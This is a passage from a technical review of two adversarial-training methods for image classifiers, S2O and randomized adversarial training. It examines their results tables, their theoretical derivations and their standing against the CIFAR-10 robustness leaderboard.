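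The 2022 paper also adds S2O to other training methods and networks. WideResNet is a wider and deeper relative of ResNet-18, and MobileNetV2 is a small network designed for phones. MART is a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently, and AVMixup trains on blends of clean and altered images with softened labels. "Standard" means plain adversarial training. All rows except the last two use CIFAR-10, and each cell gives the accuracy without and then with S2O.

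| Network | Training method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 82.89 → 84.15 | 53.81 → 55.20 | 48.6 → 49.5 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES + AWP | 82.30 → 83.79 | 56.18 → 57.29 | 51.7 → 52.4 |
| WideResNet | TRADES | 83.98 → 85.67 | 56.82 → 58.34 | 52.7 → 54.1 |
| WideResNet | TRADES + AWP | 84.99 → 86.01 | 59.67 → 61.12 | 56.2 → 55.9 |
| WideResNet | MART | 83.51 → 83.91 | 58.31 → 59.29 | 51.2 → 54.1 |
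| WideResNet | AVMixup | 92.56 → 93.72 | 59.75 → 60.43 | 39.7 → 39.3 |
| VGG16 | Standard | 81.63 → 82.57 | 49.21 → 50.53 | 43.1 → 44.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | Standard | 81.97 → 82.48 | 50.76 → 52.93 | 44.9 → 45.7 |
| WideResNet (CIFAR-100) | TRADES | 60.38 → 63.40 | 32.11 → 33.06 | 26.9 → 27.6 |
| WideResNet (CIFAR-100) | TRADES + AWP | 60.27 → 64.17 | 34.04 → 35.95 | 28.5 → 29.9 |

Counting the main ResNet-18 result, S2O raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack in nine of eleven comparisons and lowered it in two, with a median change of +0.9 points. Jin and colleagues report a standard deviation below 0.40 points over three runs. If each figure is an average of three runs with a deviation of 0.4, the difference between two figures has a standard error of about 0.33. The two losses are then within or close to the noise, and a typical gain is between two and three standard errors. Nine gains out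 of eleven are unlikely to be due to chance, although choosing the best epoch or the best α by test accuracy could inflate the gains a little.

Clean accuracy rose with S2O in all eleven comparisons, by more than three points on CIFAR-100. This is unusual for a method meant to improve robustness, so S2O may be as much a general regulariser as a defence.

### The journal version's results

Jin and colleagues later tested S2O with stronger training methods. They took a published WideResNet that other researchers had trained on a million extra images from a diffusion model, and fine-tuned it with S2O for five epochs. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 61.0% to 61.4% on CIFAR-10, by 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.3 points on Tiny-ImageNet. These gains are comparable to the run-to-run deviation in the 2022 paper. The comparison also lacks a network fine-tuned for five epochs without the S2O penalty,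 so the extra training alone could explain the gains.

The gains were much larger with AR-AT, a method that blocks some gradients so that training for clean accuracy and training for robustness interfere less with each other. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.77% to 53.16% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.18% to 27.09% on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. These are among the best results for S2O, and run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain them.

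The journal version also covers vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. On CIFAR-10, S2O raised the AutoAttack accuracy of ViT-B from 48.33% to 48.97% and that of the smaller DeiT-S from 47.26% to 48.36%. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, ViT-B rose from 64.2% to 66.4% and DeiT-S from 60.2% to 63.6%. All the Imagenette accuracies are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test on only 500 images. If so, the ViT-B gain is 11 images, and each accuracy has a sampling error of about two points.

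Jin and colleagues also tested S2O against BPDA, but this is a weak check. BPDA is an attack designed for defences that contain steps without usable gradients, and it replaces those steps with smooth approximations. S2O changes only the training, so the finished network has no such steps. On CIFAR-10, S2O raised accuracy under BPDA from 75.62% to 78.87%. But PGD-20, a standard attack, reduced the same baseline network's accuracy to 52.77%, so this version of BPDA missed many adversarial examples that PGD-20 finds.

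They also ran a faster variant that computes the penalty on attacked images only. This cut the time per epoch from 368 seconds to 340. PGD-20 accuracy fell from 55.11% to 55.02%, and clean accuracy fell from 83.65% to 82.89%. Nearly all of the robustness gain therefore comes from the activations on attacked images.

### Does later work support the correlation account?

All of these S2O results come from the group itself. The closest later work offers a different explanation of the robust generalisation gap. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, return to independent noise and ask how large it should be in each layer. The best level balances the KL divergence against the rise in training loss, which depends on the curvature. At that level, the sum of the two costs is proportional to the index:

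WCI = sum over layers of √( squared Frobenius norm of the weights × trace of the Hessian )

The trace sums the curvature of the loss over all of the layer's weights. A network with large weights and sharp curvature has a high index, which does not take correlation between weights into account. Xu and Zhang report that the index closely tracks the robust generalisation gap during adversarial training.

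In a later version, retitled *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, they allow correlated noise and derive its covariance from the training process. Their new bound includes the log-determinant of the covariance, much like the S2O bound. It also includes a curvature-weighted variance, which multiplies the variance of the weights in each direction by the curvature in that direction. They estimated both terms for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the 20 directions with the highest curvature.

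When the learning rate fell at epoch 100, the log-determinant penalty jumped, then stayed roughly constant until the rate fell again. The curvature-weighted variance dropped, then climbed as robust accuracy on test images got worse. Between epochs 100 and 150, the largest curvatures grew about fourfold. Xu and Zhang conclude that this variance term drives the overfitting.

That is evidence against weight correlation as the main cause, but it isn't a direct test. Their determinant depends on both the size of the noise and its correlation, it covers 20 directions out of millions, and they did not train a network with S2O. They cite the 2022 paper only once, in a list of works that assume independent noise, although that paper was meant to drop this assumption.

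Their analysis also casts doubt on the Laplace step. In their formula, the covariance of the weights depends on the learning rate and the gradient noise, not just on the inverse Hessian. If the gradient noise were proportional to the curvature, it would nearly cancel the inverse Hessian at a small learning rate, leaving the noise in the weights almost uncorrelated whatever correlations the inverse Hessian contained. Xu and Zhang find that gradient noise and curvature have largely the same directions, but don't show that the two are proportional.

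Wu and colleagues' explanation also centres on curvature, and S2O might work partly by flattening the loss landscape. If so, its gains should overlap with those of AWP, which flattens the landscape directly. The AutoAttack results with TRADES are mixed. On ResNet-18, AWP alone adds 3.1 points, S2O alone adds 0.9 and the two together add 3.8, nearly the sum of the separate gains. On WideResNet, the corresponding gains are 3.5, 1.4 and 3.2 points, so adding S2O to AWP gives no further improvement. On CIFAR-100, they are 1.6, 0.7 and 3.0 points, so the combined gain is more than the sum of the separate gains.

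## What does random noise on the weights add to adversarial training?

S2O's theory concerns random noise on the weights, but its training never samples that noise. In 2023, Jin and colleagues added a small random number to every weight while training a network to resist attacks. They left the noise out of the finished network, so it is deterministic and runs at its normal speed.

### The method

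Jin and colleagues start from TRADES, which penalises disagreement between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. They argue that because the attack depends on the current weights, a poorly trained network can produce misleading adversarial examples, which then push its training in the wrong direction. They hope to reduce this problem by training over many networks with slightly different weights.

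Call the weights w and the noise u, where u is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each weight. For each batch of 128 images, training goes as follows:

1. Draw one sample of u and add it to the weights.
2. Run a ten-step PGD attack on this noisy network, looking for altered images that maximise the disagreement.
3. Go back to w and update it to reduce: loss on clean images + 6 × D₀ + η × D₁ + (η/2) × D₂

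D₀, D₁ and D₂ come from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its value, slope and curvature there. For a single weight w with noise u, g(w + u) ≈ g(w) + g′(w)u + ½g″(w)u². D₀ is the disagreement between the zeroth-order terms for the clean and attacked images, D₁ between the first-order terms, and D₂ between the second-order terms. η sets the strength of D₁ and D₂. With D₀ alone, the method is almost TRADES, but with noise in the attack.

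For g(w) = w² at w = 1, with noise u = 0.01, the three Taylor terms are 1, 0.02 and 0.0001, which add up to exactly 1.01². The noise is 1% of the weight here, but real weights are much smaller than 1. Under a common initialisation, the weights in a layer of 3 by 3 filters with 512 input channels have a standard deviation of about 0.02. At w = 0.02, the terms are 0.0004, 0.0004 and 0.0001, so the first-order term is as large as the zeroth-order term. Noise of 0.01 is therefore not always the small perturbation that a Taylor expansion needs.

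### The case from flat minima

The motivation for adding noise is that flat minima may generalise better. The loss surface shifts slightly between training and test images, which can raise the loss a lot at a sharp minimum but has little effect at a flat one. In their conference slides, Jin and colleagues start from stochastic weight averaging, which finds flat minima by averaging copies of the network saved during training, and ask whether there are other ways to smooth the weights.

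Noise can do this in principle. *Improving Robust Generalization* (Wang, 2023), from the same conference, expands the average training loss under Gaussian noise. The slope term averages to zero because the noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, leaving a curvature term. In the example at w = 1, the average of 1.01² and 0.99² is 1.0001, which exceeds 1 because the square curves upwards. Training on the average loss therefore penalises curvature.

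Wang's expansion is part of a PAC-Bayes bound. Jin and colleagues don't prove one for their method, although their noise has the same form as the usual independent posterior. In an appendix, they give an argument from information theory, which they call "un-rigorous" and don't count as a contribution. The argument supports bringing the losses on clean and attacked images closer together, which TRADES already does.

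Their evidence for flatness is also indirect. They plot the loss around a few random test images and find a much smoother surface than with TRADES. However, they vary the image in these plots, not the weights. The plots suggest that the loss is more stable near those images, but they don't measure whether training found a flat minimum.

### From the noisy loss to the training penalty

Jin and colleagues aim to reduce the average disagreement between the noisy outputs on the clean and attacked images. They split this disagreement into D₀, D₁ and D₂ by claiming that the loss of a sum is at most the sum of the losses. They base this claim on Jensen's inequality and the "local convexity" of the loss landscape.

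However, Jensen's inequality applies to averages. For a convex function, the value at an average is at most the average of the values. The same does not hold for sums. For example, the square is convex, but (1 + 1)² = 4 is greater than 1² + 1² = 2. Convexity gives only a weaker bound for sums. With three terms, the square of the sum is at most three times the sum of the squares.

The inequality may still hold for the cross-entropy loss they use, but only as a loose and unhelpful bound. If a softmax turns the terms into probabilities over ten classes, two vectors close to zero have a cross-entropy of about 2.3, not zero. With small noise, D₁ and D₂ then add a nearly constant amount to the right-hand side, and the bound holds because of this added amount.

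Training doesn't minimise this bound. The bound multiplies D₁ by 6 and D₂ by 3, but Jin and colleagues use η = 0.2 in most experiments, so the multipliers in training are 0.2 and 0.1, thirty times smaller.

A sounder argument for the first-order term is available if one measures disagreement by squared difference. Let d(w) be the difference between the outputs on the clean and attacked images. Averaged over small noise, d(w + u)² is approximately

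d² + σ²(d′)² + σ²d·d″

The middle term is small when the two outputs respond in the same way to a change in the weights. Making their gradients more similar therefore removes part of the curvature, and showing this doesn't require Jensen's inequality. This supports the general idea, but the actual computation departs further from it.

Another appendix describes that computation. Jin and colleagues first replace D₁ with the distance between the two gradients, which removes u. They then add up the gradient differences for each neuron before squaring, so differences of +1 and −1 give 0 instead of the true squared distance of 2. Finally, they train on a cross-entropy between the network's outputs on the attacked image and the vector of these sums, together with a mirror-image term for the clean image. They reason that where a sum is large, raising the matching output on the attacked image should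 reduce the sum. They cite the chain rule in support but don't prove the claim.

They treat the second-order term the same way. In the code, published as *Randomized Adversarial Training* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2023), they simplify it further by replacing a Kronecker product, which multiplies every pair of entries, with a Hadamard product, which multiplies only matching entries.

So the only random noise left in the training is the single sample in each attack. The rest is a deterministic penalty on differences between gradients. The experiments don't separate the effects of the two, because the baselines are TRADES and AWP without noise in the attack. Jin and colleagues also don't try the obvious alternative of computing the update at w + u for one random u. On average, that gives the correct gradient of the noisy loss for a fixed set of attacked images, and it needs no expansion or second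 derivatives. The method is best seen as a heuristic and judged by its results.

### Results and costs

The main experiments use WideResNet-34-10, which has a depth of 34 and a widening factor of 10. Each cell lists three accuracies in order: the baseline, the baseline with the first-order term, and the baseline with both terms.

| Data | Baseline | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
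| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 84.65 → 85.51 → 85.98 | 56.68 → 58.34 → 58.47 | 53.0 → 54.0 → 54.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES + AWP | 85.17 → 86.10 → 86.12 | 59.64 → 61.47 → 61.45 | 56.2 → 57.1 → 57.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 60.22 → 63.01 → 62.93 | 32.11 → 33.26 → 33.36 | 26.9 → 28.1 → 27.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES + AWP | 60.38 → 63.98 → 64.71 | 34.09 → 35.36 → 35.73 | 28.6 → 29.8 → 30.2 |

With both terms, AutoAttack accuracy rises by 1.0 to 1.6 points and clean accuracy by 1.0 to 4.3 points. Most of the gain in robustness comes from the first-order term. Adding the second-order term changes AutoAttack accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.4 points, which is hard to tell from variation between runs, since the standard deviation over three runs is "< 0.40%".

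The new method's gains are about as large on top of AWP as without it. If the method also worked mainly by flattening the loss landscape, its gains should overlap with AWP's and be smaller when the two are combined. The similar gains are therefore weak evidence against the flatness explanation, but nobody seems to have tested that explanation directly.

Results on smaller networks are mixed. Adding noise raises MobileNetV2's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.4 points over TRADES and 1.7 over AWP, but raises VGG16's by only 0.1 and 0.2. The gains are also smaller when the attack is limited by the total length of the change rather than by the change to each colour value. Under that limit, ResNet-18 with AWP improves by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, 0.6 on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on SVHN.

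The method slows training and uses more memory. On one A100 graphics processor, an epoch with WideResNet takes 1,666 seconds with TRADES, 2,161 with the first-order term added and 2,362 with both terms. Over 200 epochs, training takes 131 hours with both terms, compared with 93 for TRADES, and memory use rises from 12.9 to 26.4 gigabytes. The first-order term alone needs 20.6 gigabytes and gives most of the benefit, so using it alone looks like the better choice.

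The absolute robust accuracies are probably inflated, because Jin and colleagues saved about 37 checkpoints between epochs 100 and 200 and report the highest robust accuracy among them. The clean accuracy comes from the checkpoint with the best PGD-20 result, so a row of results may combine figures from different checkpoints. This selection affects the gains over the baselines less if they chose the baselines' checkpoints in the same way.

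They also chose η by comparing accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. With both terms, AutoAttack accuracy was 48.4, 49.7, 50.3, 48.9 and 49.6% as η rose from 0.05 to 0.4. The differences between neighbouring settings are nearly as large as the method's usual gain, so the peak at η = 0.2 may be partly luck. But they kept that setting for the other networks and datasets, so the WideResNet results are more convincing than the ResNet-18 ones.

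Jin and colleagues report 55.13% under PGD-20 and 50.8% under AutoAttack for this ResNet-18 in their text, but 54.91% and 50.3% for the same setting in their table. They compare it with a published network trained with stochastic weight averaging, which had 49.44% under AutoAttack. The ResNet-18 leads by 1.4 points with the figure in the text and 0.9 with the one in the table.

### Comparison with S2O

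The 2022 and 2023 papers share several baselines, but their runs differ slightly. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy before and after adding each method.

| Network and data | Baseline | S2O | Randomized adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 47.1 → 48.3 | 47.1 → 48.7 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 52.7 → 54.1 | 53.0 → 54.2 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | TRADES + AWP | 56.2 → 55.9 | 56.2 → 57.4 |
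| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 26.9 → 27.6 | 26.9 → 27.9 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | TRADES + AWP | 28.5 → 29.9 | 28.6 → 30.2 |

Randomized adversarial training has the larger gain in four of the five rows, but the only clear difference is with AWP on CIFAR-10, where S2O slightly lowers robust accuracy. That difference would not show under PGD-20, where both methods raise accuracy by 1.4 to 1.9 points. S2O adds about 20% to the training time on ResNet-18, compared with 42% for randomized adversarial training on WideResNet. The two could in principle work together, since one penalises redundant activations and the other penalises differences between gradients, but neither paper reports combining them.

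The 2023 method has had little visible follow-up. The clearest later comparison is in the group's own journal version of S2O, where Jin and colleagues list the method at 54.2% on CIFAR-10. That is its result with TRADES, rather than the higher 57.4% with AWP. They also list the network as WideResNet-34-20, which is twice as wide as the one in the 2023 paper.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 today

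RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by robust accuracy, using the AutoAttack figure unless another evaluation has found a lower one. It doesn't list the 2023 method either. Its top two WideResNet-34-10 entries trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, both from 2022, score 58.04% and 57.81%. The method's 57.4% would come third, so it was competitive for its network and data.

The overall leader is far ahead, at 73.71%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached that figure by training a much larger network, WideResNet-94-16, with 300 million synthetic images. The record has barely moved since. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much clean accuracy models lose when they are made robust, counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard under the usual limit, none published after 2024. *Lipschitz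 Thinking*, a survey from October 2026, still gives 74% as the best result.

Data and network size account for most of the gap between 58% and 74%. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) lists results for one earlier recipe that uses images from a diffusion model. WideResNet-28-10 reaches 63.35% with 1 million synthetic images, and 67.31% with 20 million images and six times as many epochs. WideResNet-70-16 reaches 70.69% with 50 million images. The leader scores another three points higher with a larger network and six times as many images.

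The RobustBench entries from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020) show fairly clearly that a larger network alone adds little robust accuracy. Without extra images, moving from WideResNet-34-20 to WideResNet-70-16 raised robust accuracy from 56.82% to 57.14%. Extra images raised the larger network to 65.87%. Even a ResNet-18 on the leaderboard reaches 58.50% with 100 million synthetic images, more than the best WideResNet-34-10 without them.

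Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy from this route will level off near 90%. In a small test, they estimated that people would also level off there, because some attacks change an image so much that it no longer matches its label. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, their scaling law implies that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as were used to train the current leader.

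Better training methods could still be valuable if their gains add to those from data. S2O's gain shrank to 0.4 points on a network already trained with a million synthetic images. The 2023 paper has no such experiment, so it is unclear whether randomized adversarial training would do any better.
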